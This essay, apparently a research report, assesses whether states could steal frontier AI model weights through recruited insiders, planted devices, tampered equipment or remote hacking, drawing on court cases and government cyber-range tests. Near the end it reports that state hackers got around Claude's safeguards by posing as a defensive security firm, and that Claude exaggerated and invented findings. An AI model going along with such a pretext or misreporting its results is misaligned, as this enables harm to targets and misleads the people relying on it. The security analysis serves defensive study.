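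Prosecutors had some evidence linking Ding to the Chinese state. He had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, and his list of prospective customers included state-owned companies. But most of this came months after the uploads. Chhabria found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it trade secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He thought the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to hope he could make money from the Chinese government. Prosecutors also offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the documents to anyone.

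On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). By October Ding was appealing, and the US State Department had sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions cover five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions do not require a criminal court's standard of proof, so they do not settle the question on which the prosecutors lost.

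Going by the public record, a sceptic is therefore wrong to cite Ding as an example of state recruitment. The case still supports the sceptic's argument, because a state could have approached Ding, or bought from him, and got everything he had without hacking Google.

The case of an Nvidia employee in Taiwan is even less relevant. Taiwanese prosecutors detained the employee in a chip-smuggling investigation, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The investigation concerns breaches of export rules, not spying on Nvidia, though smuggled chips could help a state run a stolen model.

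### What one person can carry out of a top-secret network

Strict security at the National Security Agency (NSA) did not stop Edward Snowden from taking classified documents. He was a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, where his work as a systems administrator gave him unusually broad access to classified networks. The House Intelligence Committee's 2016 review concluded that he began removing documents in the summer of 2012 and had taken about 1.5 million by the time he left for Hong Kong in May 2013. Snowden disputes official figures of this size. The public learned of the theft when newspapers began printing the documents in June 2013, and he then named himself as the source.

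Snowden gave the documents to journalists, and nobody has proved that a foreign state recruited him or directed the theft. His later life in Russia has led to many allegations, but they concern events after he left the NSA.

The case of Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, better shows how much data an insider can take. He had been taking material for around 20 years when the FBI searched his home and car in 2016. Agents seized boxes of paper and about 50 terabytes of data, which is many times the size of a trillion-weight model. Not all of the data was classified. Prosecutors never showed that he gave it to anyone, and in 2019 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

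Snowden and Martin both held top-secret clearances. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes protection equivalent to that required for top-secret intelligence, but RAND evidently does not think this is enough, because it also calls for an isolated network and data transfer rules that would prevent even people with approved access from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Snowden and Martin worked in places that had a secret network but no effective limits of this kind. Their cases show that clearances and guarded buildings do not stop an authorised person from leaving with terabytes. They are weaker evidence about a company that has built a system specifically to stop large copies.

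Peter Williams's theft is closer to stealing model weights, because the value of what he took lay in working software. He ran Trenchant, which develops hacking tools for Western governments and is a subsidiary of the American defence company L3Harris. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to selling trade secrets to a Russian broker over three years, including at least eight components of such tools. TechCrunch reported that when the company learned of a leak, it put him in charge of the investigation.

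The US government identified the broker as Operation Zero and in February 2026 sanctioned the firm and its owner, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Operation Zero advertises the Russian government as a customer, but Williams sold to the broker for money, and prosecutors did not need to show that a Russian service had recruited him. A state that wanted model weights could also use a broker, and the employee might never learn who the buyer was.

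### Have insiders ever leaked weights?

People with authorised access seem to have leaked model weights, though not for a state as far as anyone knows. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA weights to researchers who applied for them, and somebody posted a copy online about a week later. In January 2024 an older Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of an early-access customer.

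Both companies had already sent the files to outsiders, so the leakers did not have to get past the protections around a central store. These cases show that leaking files takes little effort once someone has a copy they can move freely, but not that an engineer could get the weights of an unreleased model out of OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Coercion through relatives abroad

Strong evidence shows that states threaten people through their families. In 2023 a New York jury convicted three men over a Chinese government campaign to force a former official living in New Jersey to return to China. Its organizers had flown his elderly father to the United States to pressure him. RAND cites reports that China has intimidated and coerced exiles around the world on an unparalleled scale.

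There is much less evidence that China uses such threats to get AI secrets. It comes mainly from unnamed sources who told Harris and Harris about pressure on researchers through their relatives and property. In the prosecutions described here, the apparent motives were money and career prospects. Prosecutors did not claim that anyone had threatened Ding's or Wei's family. Victims of coercion may be too frightened to come forward, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

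Having relatives in China is at most a reason someone might need protection. The notice board of Navy recruits suggests that Chinese intelligence looks for people with ties to China, but the sailors on it had done nothing wrong. American prosecutors have mistakenly treated such ties as grounds for suspicion before. Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, stood trial on charges of hiding links to a Chinese university from NASA. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* reports that a judge acquitted him because there was no evidence that he intended to deceive the agency. His case was part of the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that the Biden administration ended in 2022 after a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin.

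Chhabria had a similar worry about the case against Ding. In April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it if a different country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still upheld the theft convictions, which rested on what Ding had copied.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who will spy. Montes, Snowden and Martin were American, as was Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow, and Williams is Australian. People can also be coerced without having family abroad. RAND notes that even a minor criminal can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab them.

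### What court cases leave out

Court records include only spies who were caught, and many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The absence of a known case of stolen weights is therefore weak evidence of safety. If three states had each stolen weights through an insider, and each theft had a 10% chance of becoming public by now, there would still be a 73% chance that none had. With a 50% chance of exposure for each theft, that would fall to 12.5%, but nobody outside the intelligence services has a good way to choose between those two exposure rates.

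This secrecy helps the sceptic's case less than it might seem to, because RAND's warning covers hacking as well as spying, and successful hackers also stay hidden. Unseen thefts are a reason to raise estimates of both h, the chance of theft by other routes, and r, the chance of theft by remote intrusion. If r is higher than the public record suggests, hacking already matters more than the sceptic allows.

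Known cases are also an unrepresentative sample of insiders. They include people who drew attention to themselves, as Ding did on stage, and people who lived where American police could arrest them. Court outcomes depend on what prosecutors can prove in public, and a government may prefer to lose a charge, or never bring one, rather than reveal an intelligence source. So a state might have been involved in some cases where no court found that it was, though that possibility is no reason to assume it was.

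Court records are even worse at showing how often recruitment fails. An engineer who ignores a strange LinkedIn message creates no criminal case, and a company that catches someone early may quietly dismiss them. Nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many people refused. The records are better at showing how long an insider can operate. Ding, Snowden, Martin and Williams each continued for many months or years, although cases that companies stopped within a day are less likely to have become famous.

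### Why recruitment can fail

The main argument that AI-automated hacking still matters is that recruiting insiders takes time, risks exposing the spy agency, and may produce a recruit who cannot reach the weights.

Time is probably the weakest of these obstacles for a top state. Alzabarah's case took about three months, but training a candidate and waiting for a company to hire them could take years. By then the model the state originally wanted may be obsolete. The delay would matter little to a patient intelligence service, because an employee who stays in a useful job can take whichever model is newest. It would matter more if the state suddenly needed one particular model.

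Exposure is more serious. Suppose that ten people can copy a model's weights, and each has a 10% chance of agreeing to help a given intelligence service. If the service could approach all ten without consequences, it would have a 65% chance of recruiting at least one. But suppose that anyone who refuses has a 20% chance of reporting the approach, and that a report makes the company lock down the weights. If the service approaches people one at a time, its chance of success falls to 34%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a modest willingness to report approaches can nearly halve the chance that recruitment succeeds.

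A good recruiter would raise the odds further by assessing people first and approaching only the most promising. Lying about his identity protects the state from blame, though the company can still react if the employee reports the approach. The lie may also reassure the employee. An engineer who believes he is selling to a business may expect a sentence like Ding's, whereas knowingly helping a foreign intelligence service could bring one like Wei's. Even ordinary trade secret cases can bring much harsher sentences than Ding's. The US Department of Justice announced a 46-month sentence for Chenguang Gong, an engineer who took more than 3,600 files from a research company, including technology for detecting missile launches.

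Usable access is the obstacle a company can do most about. Ding worked on the machines that trained Google's models, but there is no public evidence that he could have copied one of them. At SL3, RAND's benchmark calls for authorised staff to use an interface that makes copying difficult, and for several people to approve sensitive operations. In the example above, if copying the weights took two cooperating insiders instead of one, the service's chance of finding enough recruits would fall from 65% to 26%, even if nobody reported anything. The NSA announced a similar two-person rule after Snowden's leaks.

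The number of people with access matters just as much. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company could not secure its weights without cutting the number of authorised people, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. With 50 authorised people and the same 10% chance for each, a state would have a 97% chance of finding two willing helpers, so the two-person rule would achieve very little. The sceptic's premise is therefore plausible for a company that lets many employees copy its weights, but much less plausible if only a few can do so, and never alone.

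## Planted devices, entry to buildings and intercepted equipment

Even a company that lets very few people copy its weights has to keep them on machines that other firms make and deliver, often in buildings that other firms run. A state that fails to recruit the right employee could target the buildings and equipment instead. This supports the sceptics' first premise only if such operations often succeed and the state obtains the weights.

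Most physical spying produces something that helps with a theft but does not complete it. The table shows what each method takes and what a thief would still need.

| Method | What it takes | What it usually yields | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden recorder | Someone who can enter the room, and often return to it | Conversations | Any access to the weights |
| Intercepting a wireless network | People and equipment within range | Login details | A way from that login to the weights |
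| Leaked signals | A sensor close to the machine | Keys, or details of a model's architecture | A copy of the encrypted weights |
| Entry to an office | A pass, a pretext or a break-in | Laptops, passwords, a place to leave a device | Access to the servers that hold the weights |
| Entry to a data centre | The same, plus knowing which machine matters | Disks, or a direct connection to a server | Usually the key |
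| Altered equipment | Control of a factory, a warehouse or a shipment | A hidden foothold in the network | A way to find the weights and send them out |

### The recorder at OpenAI

On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI determined that somebody had planted it about two days earlier, but could not read its encrypted contents. People in the room often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

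On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, a crime that carries up to five years in prison. A conviction would not require proof that he stole trade secrets or worked for a foreign state.

The criminal complaint relies heavily on video. Cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which filmed him coming in and checking behind the television on 5 October, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI had already found the device by then, although some later press reports say he planted it that day.

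Also on 5 October, security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found his wallet and a second encrypted recorder, which they removed. When he got the bag back, he reported a credit card, about $500 and two AirPods missing but did not mention the recorder, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

Prosecutors also allege that Alfozan prepared by looking up meeting rooms and calendars in a productivity tool and using his wife's AI chatbot account to ask technical questions about recording and encryption.

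OpenAI said its own AI models also helped it to understand the device and where it came from, and to identify the employee who planted it. The company has not explained what the models did, so outsiders cannot tell how much the models added to the camera footage. OpenAI fired Alfozan and said, while the FBI was still investigating, that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

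### Allegations of a Saudi link

The complaint does not explain why Alfozan wanted the recordings. Whether the case is evidence of how states operate depends on his links to the Saudi government. Prosecutors have so far alleged contacts but have not proved that anyone directed him.

On 19 October Judge Alex Tse ordered the Saudi engineer held without bail as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Prosecutors said the Saudi government had booked one-way flights for him and his family for 12 October. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount, which Tse compared to a blank cheque.

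Tse had changed his mind by 24 November, when he said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. He released Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor. Alfozan was to pay half and three old friends were to guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

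The defence argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and his trial is due to start in January 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

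The day after Tse's ruling, prosecutors asked the court to put Alfozan back in custody, and the court set a hearing for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

Prosecutors now allege much more than they did in October. They say investigators found dozens of meeting recordings, at least one involving representatives of foreign governments, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). They also say Alfozan had AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content, and that he exchanged messages about Saudi AI projects with a member of the royal family and with a government ministry.

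No trial has tested any of this. The messages may also have an ordinary explanation, since Alfozan's LinkedIn profile lists him as a part-time partner at a Saudi venture capital firm.

### What a recorder can pick up

An engineer allegedly recorded OpenAI's executives for some time with a device whose main part, according to TechSpot, sells for about $14. If true, that would be a serious leak of research ideas and business plans. But a recorder cannot capture model weights, and at most it can help with the first step of a theft, if someone mentions where the company stores a model or who looks after it.

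The case is also weak evidence that a state can get close without inside help. Alfozan worked at the company and could walk around the building. A foreign intelligence service with nobody on the staff would need a visitor, a cleaner or a burglar, and whoever planted the device might have to go back for it.

### Four Russians in The Hague

Some close-access teams work from outside the building. On 10 April 2018 four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew into Amsterdam on diplomatic passports. They parked a rental car at a hotel next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW was then examining the nerve agent used to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Dutch officers caught the team on 13 April with equipment in the boot for intercepting logins to the OPCW's wireless network,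 though Russia called the trip routine.

A US indictment published that October describes the same unit's work elsewhere. Prosecutors alleged that in 2016 two of the men went to Lausanne, Switzerland, where anti-doping officials were attending a conference, and broke into a hotel's wireless network to get into a Canadian official's laptop. Colleagues then used the stolen login details to enter his organisation's network in Canada.

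The travellers got a way in, and hackers did the rest remotely. Somebody parked outside OpenAI or Anthropic would face the same limit. Capturing an engineer's password might help, but the weights would not pass through the car.

According to the indictment, the GRU sent people when remote hacking had failed to capture login details, or when the hacked accounts did not have enough access. This gives the sceptic some support, because it shows a state switching to physical methods when remote hacking falls short. But the GRU evidently preferred to hack remotely, so it will need fewer trips if AI helps its hackers succeed more often.

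### Leaked signals

American engineers learned during the Second World War that a machine's stray signals can reveal the information it processes. According to a declassified NSA history, engineers from the telephone company Bell sat across a New York street from a room of military encryption machines, recorded the machines' signals for about an hour, and recovered about three-quarters of the secret text.

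In modern experiments, researchers have recovered encryption keys from the faint sounds a laptop makes. They have also used electromagnetic emissions to work out the architecture of a small AI model running on a Google chip, and the weights of small image-recognition models on an Nvidia board. But they had the devices and could place a probe beside the chip. A leading model is far larger and runs on many chips at once, in a hall full of similar machines.

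Simple arithmetic shows why many of RAND's experts thought that signals could leak a key but not a whole model. In 2024 the Israeli researcher Mordechai Guri reported sending data out of an isolated computer by radio at about 1,000 bits per second, after first infecting it with malicious software. At that rate:

- a 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a second
- the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model take about 500 years.

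A signal attack a thousand times faster would still take six months. A key is also useless without the encrypted weights, so a thief who captures one by radio has to get the file some other way.

### Inside a data centre

Entering the data centre brings a thief much closer to the file, and criminals have managed it. In October 2007, robbers cut through a wall at a hosting company's data centre in Chicago, attacked the night manager with a stun gun and left with at least 20 servers.

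A similar raid on an AI company would probably fail to get the weights. A model in use sits in the memory of many chips, and that memory loses its contents when it loses power. Two terabytes of weights would need 11 Nvidia B200 chips, which have 192 gigabytes each. The permanent copies are on disks, which a careful company encrypts. The company would also know about the raid at once, although it couldn't recover a copy that the raiders had already taken.

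A quieter intruder could connect to a machine while it is running. Chipmakers sell a defence called confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in a server's memory so that even the people who run the server can't read it. In 2025 several teams of researchers showed that someone with physical access and cheap equipment could defeat Intel's and AMD's versions. TEE.fail, a paper on one of these attacks, says the attack could undermine Nvidia's protection too. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside what their products are meant to stop. So a company cannot assume that encryption will prevent someone in the server room from stealing the weights.

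The midpoints of RAND's scores give a top-priority state operation (OC5) a 90% chance of getting past a building's controls, a 70% chance of reaching sensitive systems directly and a 50% chance of defeating the hardware's physical security. A theft that needed all three would succeed about 32% of the time. This estimate is crude, because the experts did not mean the scores to be multiplied, some thefts would skip a stage, and a state can try more than once, but it is far below the 90% that the sceptic's argument requires.

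Someone authorized to be in the building has better odds than an intruder. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia chips, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day, and traced most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Technicians have to replace failed parts, so they are constantly in and out of such data halls. A state that recruits one of them doesn't have to break in, but it still faces all the difficulties of using an insider.

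Discarded equipment can also expose data. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Morgan Stanley $35 million after the bank hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data to dispose of old drives and servers. Some were auctioned online with customers' information still on them. Someone who bought an AI company's old disks could get the weights only if the company had neither encrypted nor wiped the disks.

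### Equipment altered on the way

A state doesn't have to enter a building if the owner carries the spying device inside. The clearest public account comes from a 2010 internal NSA document, which Snowden leaked and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014. In it, an NSA manager described how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign targets and took them to a secret location. Staff there installed hidden devices called beacon implants, repacked the equipment and sent it on. The manager called such operations "some of the most productive" carried out by the agency's hacking unit.

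In the manager's example, one implant contacted the NSA over the internet after several months, which let the agency break further into the device and explore the network around it. The physical work gave the agency's hackers a place to start. A state using the same method against an AI company would still have to find the weights, gain read access to them and send them back.

Spies have sometimes obtained secrets directly from equipment they had altered. In 1984 the NSA found Soviet bugs in 16 electric typewriters used by American diplomats in Moscow and Leningrad. The bugs recorded keystrokes and sent them by radio to listeners nearby, and some had been working for up to eight years. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. The two agencies rigged many of the machines so that they could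 read the buyers' messages.

These operations stayed hidden for years, but they only had to capture text, which is very compact. A typist produces a few bytes a second, which even a weak radio can transmit, and Crypto AG's customers broadcast their own messages to anyone listening. Model weights are much larger, and AI companies don't broadcast them.

A well-known report of altered servers is much less reliable. In 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on circuit boards made for Supermicro, an American server company, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it, and British and American security agencies said they had no reason to doubt the denials. Nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. Such an operation is technically possible, but the report is poor evidence for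 the sceptic.

### Who can reach an AI company's equipment

An AI data centre has a long supply chain. Nvidia designs many of the chips, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. The memory comes largely from South Korea. Other firms build the chips into servers, often in Taiwan or Mexico. Chinese companies such as Innolight are among the largest makers of the optical modules that link servers together. The data centre also needs switches, cooling systems and power equipment, and contractors to install it all.

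Many developers do not own the data centres they use. OpenAI uses a large one in Abilene, Texas, that Crusoe built and Oracle runs, so it depends on other companies' guards and choice of suppliers. A big cloud provider may have more experience of physical security than a young AI company, but the arrangement also involves people whom the developer did not hire and may never have heard of.

So a state could try to tamper with equipment at many points, though some are more useful than others. The NSA had an advantage because it was intercepting American products, and American firms and officials could presumably help it. China has no such advantage with equipment shipped from Taiwan to Texas. It has much more influence over parts made in Chinese factories, but an optical module has access only to the data that passes through it, which may be encrypted.

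A spy at a factory also has to know where the servers will end up. Suppose that one server in a hundred will ever hold a complete, readable copy of a model. A state that alters ten servers at random has about a 10% chance of including one of those. It could alter a thousand, but then a repair technician would be much more likely to notice something odd. The real share may be higher or lower, and a state that knows which shipment is going to which room would have much better odds.

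The timing of deliveries also limits how often a state can try to intercept equipment. A company might buy most of the equipment for a new site over a few months and keep it for years. A state that misses one order may therefore wait a long time for another, while hackers can try again the next day.

### Getting the data back out

The weights still have to get from an altered machine to the thief. Radio signals too weak for the company to notice are probably too slow to carry them, so the thief needs the network, a storage device or someone to collect something.

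Stealing the weights over the network is more feasible than the figure of 500 years suggests. At six megabits per second, about the rate of a high-definition video stream, two terabytes would take a month to send. That much traffic could easily go unnoticed in a busy data centre if nobody has limited or checked what the machines holding the weights can send. RAND notes that developers usually need to keep their models available online, which makes it hard to isolate the systems completely. If a developer does isolate them, an implant may have nothing to connect to, in which case somebody will have to enter the building.

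Stuxnet crossed an air gap in Iran, but its makers had to get software into the plant, whereas someone stealing model weights has to get terabytes out.

### The cost of being caught

People on the ground also face risks that hackers at home do not. The four GRU officers suffered very little personally, because the Dutch put them on a plane to Moscow the same day. Someone without a diplomatic passport could go to prison. The GRU itself suffered more harm. The Dutch published the men's names and photographs, and Bellingcat investigators then found 305 people who had registered cars at a GRU unit's address. The Dutch also found a laptop with traces of earlier trips to Switzerland, Brazil and Malaysia.

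A failed hack can also expose methods, but it rarely lets the victim catch the officers involved and seize what they are carrying. This is a reason to think that a state able to use physical access would often hold back, especially if hacking offers a reasonable chance of getting the same thing. The reason is weaker if the state sees the weights as one of its most important targets, because it may then accept a diplomatic row or use local people who do not know whom they are working for.

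### Which steps AI could speed up

AI can help spies collect public information about buildings and suppliers, and design and program devices. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors allege that a chatbot answered technical questions and that AI transcribed the recordings. The transcription may have mattered more, because an engineer could probably have built a recorder without help, but one person would need days to listen to dozens of long meetings. Without AI, an intelligence service with hundreds of microphones would need a large staff to listen to the recordings.

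Researchers have also used machine learning for about a decade to pick secret keys out of noisy signals. Better machine learning may recover a key from fewer or fainter measurements, and so from a little further away, but it can't make a computer leak data fast enough for stealing a whole model's weights this way to be practical.

AI-automated hacking could also reduce the need to tamper with equipment. A state plants a flaw in a server because it can't find one already there. The software built into servers and network equipment contains many accidental flaws, and AI is now good at finding flaws. A state that finds a suitable one can use it in every machine of that type that it can reach over a network, without intercepting any shipments.

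The rest of the work is still physical, and a better model does not make the people who do it harder to arrest, and may make them easier to catch. OpenAI said its models helped trace the recorder to one employee, and the FBI arrested him nine days after staff found the device.

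## What remote intrusion already gives states, and what AI adds

Recruiting staff or tampering with equipment can fail, and can expose the people who try it. A state that can steal weights remotely avoids these problems. The sceptics' second premise is that AI adds little to what a top state's hackers can already do remotely. A cruder version of the argument is that spies have always mattered more than hackers for stealing closely held secrets, but there is little public evidence for this.

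### Large thefts without a recruit

States have apparently stolen very valuable secrets over networks. The table gives some of the best-documented cases. Investigators or journalists linked all of them to China, which denies carrying out such attacks.

| Victim | What the hackers took | How long they had access |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 | Source code, reportedly for the system that checked users' passwords | Reportedly less than two days for the code |
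| An organisation that the security firm Mandiant did not name | 6.5 terabytes of compressed data | Ten months |
| US Office of Personnel Management, 2014–15 | Background-check records on 21.5 million people | About a year |
| NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, 2017–20 | Chip designs, according to the newspaper *NRC* | More than two years |
| Microsoft's email customers, 2023 | Emails from 22 organisations, including about 60,000 from the US State Department | At least six weeks |

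Google announced in January 2010 that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and had targeted at least 20 other large companies. The *New York Times* later reported that the theft began when an employee in China clicked a link in an instant message. The hackers didn't need to recruit the employee or send a spy near Google, though a sceptic could say the operation combined hacking with insider access, because the employee helped unknowingly.

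More than a decade ago, hackers without AI could already take as much data from one organisation as a large model contains. Mandiant reported in 2013 that a single Chinese army unit had taken hundreds of terabytes from at least 141 organisations, and had stayed in their networks for nearly a year on average. The most relevant case for model weights is its largest theft, 6.5 terabytes from one unnamed organisation over ten months. A trillion-weight model is about two terabytes, less than a third of that. At the same average rate, about two megabits per second, stealing it would take about three months.

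The 2023 theft began with a much smaller item, a signing key, which is a secret number that Microsoft's systems used to confirm that a user had logged in. The hackers used it to read the email of the US commerce secretary, the US ambassador to China and others until the State Department noticed. A company like Microsoft should guard such a key about as carefully as an AI developer guards its weights. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, called the intrusion preventable.

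However, Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key. Its leading theory was that the key had accidentally left its protected system and the hackers then found it through an engineer's account. It also considered dozens of other explanations, including that an insider took the key when Microsoft created it.

These cases do not prove that hackers achieve more than spies. A hack often leaves traces that investigators can find years later, while a careful spy may leave none, so the public hears about a larger share of hacks. But if hackers could take so much from Google and from Microsoft's customers, a sceptic needs a specific reason to think model weights are different.

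### Why model weights may be harder to reach

The victims of remote intrusions kept most of the stolen data where many people needed to use it. Staff read email on laptops and phones, and programmers routinely copy source code to their own machines. Hardly anyone needs a personal copy of a model's weights, so a developer can restrict copying much more tightly and keep spare copies on machines with no outside connection, where hackers cannot steal them without help from an insider.

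Many victims also made basic mistakes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that even state-linked hackers often used known flaws that victims had been slow to fix (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A company that fixes flaws promptly and restricts access to its weights should be a much harder target than the Office of Personnel Management.

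Judging by the security reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI, AI companies have probably put in place only some of the defences needed to prevent large copies of their weights. Past thefts are therefore fairly good evidence of how easily states could steal weights from an ordinary corporate network, but poor evidence of how easily they could steal them from a store built to prevent large copies. AI could matter most for networks between these extremes, which have strong defences but are not isolated from other networks.

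### Tests on simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures their hacking ability by having them attack simulated networks, called cyber ranges, without human help.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI estimated that the attack would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

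AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security. To succeed, a model had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

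Two OpenAI models did so in every completed run, as the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Results published | April 2026 | December 2026 |
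| Best model at the time | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Full successes | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Route for the model to find | Planted by AISI | None planted |
| Security | Weak | Hardened, with automated protection |
| Defenders responding | None | None |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. RAND assumes a budget of $1,000 for an amateur attacker (OC1), enough for five median runs, and $10 million for a standard state operation (OC4), enough for almost 60,000. A real attack has other costs, but a state could easily afford to run the AI.

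AISI cannot say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, but GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the two ranges give some idea. The model nearly completes The Last Ones, according to the AI news site The Decoder, but it did not come close to a reliable method for Zero Energy, the newer range.

AISI reported that both Astra models succeeded by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. Maschmeyer had argued in April that AI models become less useful as an operation moves from finding flaws to exploiting them. The December result is strong evidence against that claim, at least where no one is actively defending.

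Other tests had similar results. The security company Irregular gave the models 226 hacking challenges based on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

### Control of a network is only part of a theft

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real company's network in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. It also had to turn off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. A setup error let the models reach internal systems without breaking in first. They still had no passwords, but they started with roughly the access of an intruder who already had a foothold in the network or help from an employee.

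The network was small, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. All 12 successes were on that one network, and the model's success rate on a different company's network could be much lower. Even on Zero Energy, a model with a true success rate of 80% would succeed 12 times in a row about 7% of the time.

The test differs most from weight theft in its goal. The models had to recover a single administrator's credential, a tiny amount of data, and they had no internet access. AISI did not ask them to find a file of several terabytes, copy it and send it out. The range mainly tested the second of the four steps in a theft, gaining access. An intruder with administrator access can often do the rest, but not if the developer has capped outgoing data or keeps the weights on a system that the administrator does not control.

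In other respects AISI may have understated the danger. It called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). It did not measure how much a model could help a human attacker, but a top state would have skilled people guiding the model and more money to spend on each attempt.

A hostile state might not be able to use such a model. OpenAI offers the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra only to approved security users and monitors what they do. A state would have to deceive OpenAI, get around the safeguards on the public version, build a comparable model, or steal the weights of a strong hacking model and remove its safeguards. It could then use the stolen model for further thefts.

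### Campaigns by state hackers

Chinese state hackers have already got around such safeguards in the campaign that Maschmeyer cited. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and described it in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

The hackers had persuaded Claude that it was working for a cybersecurity firm on a defensive test, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Claude did most of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions, such as whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

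Anthropic did not name the victims. The campaign was a poor test of what a top state could do to an AI company, because the attackers spread their effort over many organisations and used a commercial model whose owner could watch them. It is better evidence that a state-backed group thought AI was worth using despite those drawbacks.

Russian spies seem to find AI useful even though they are already skilled hackers. Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic found a group using Claude against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. The activity matched that of Midnight Blizzard, which Western agencies link to Russia's foreign intelligence service and which broke into Microsoft executives' email in 2023.

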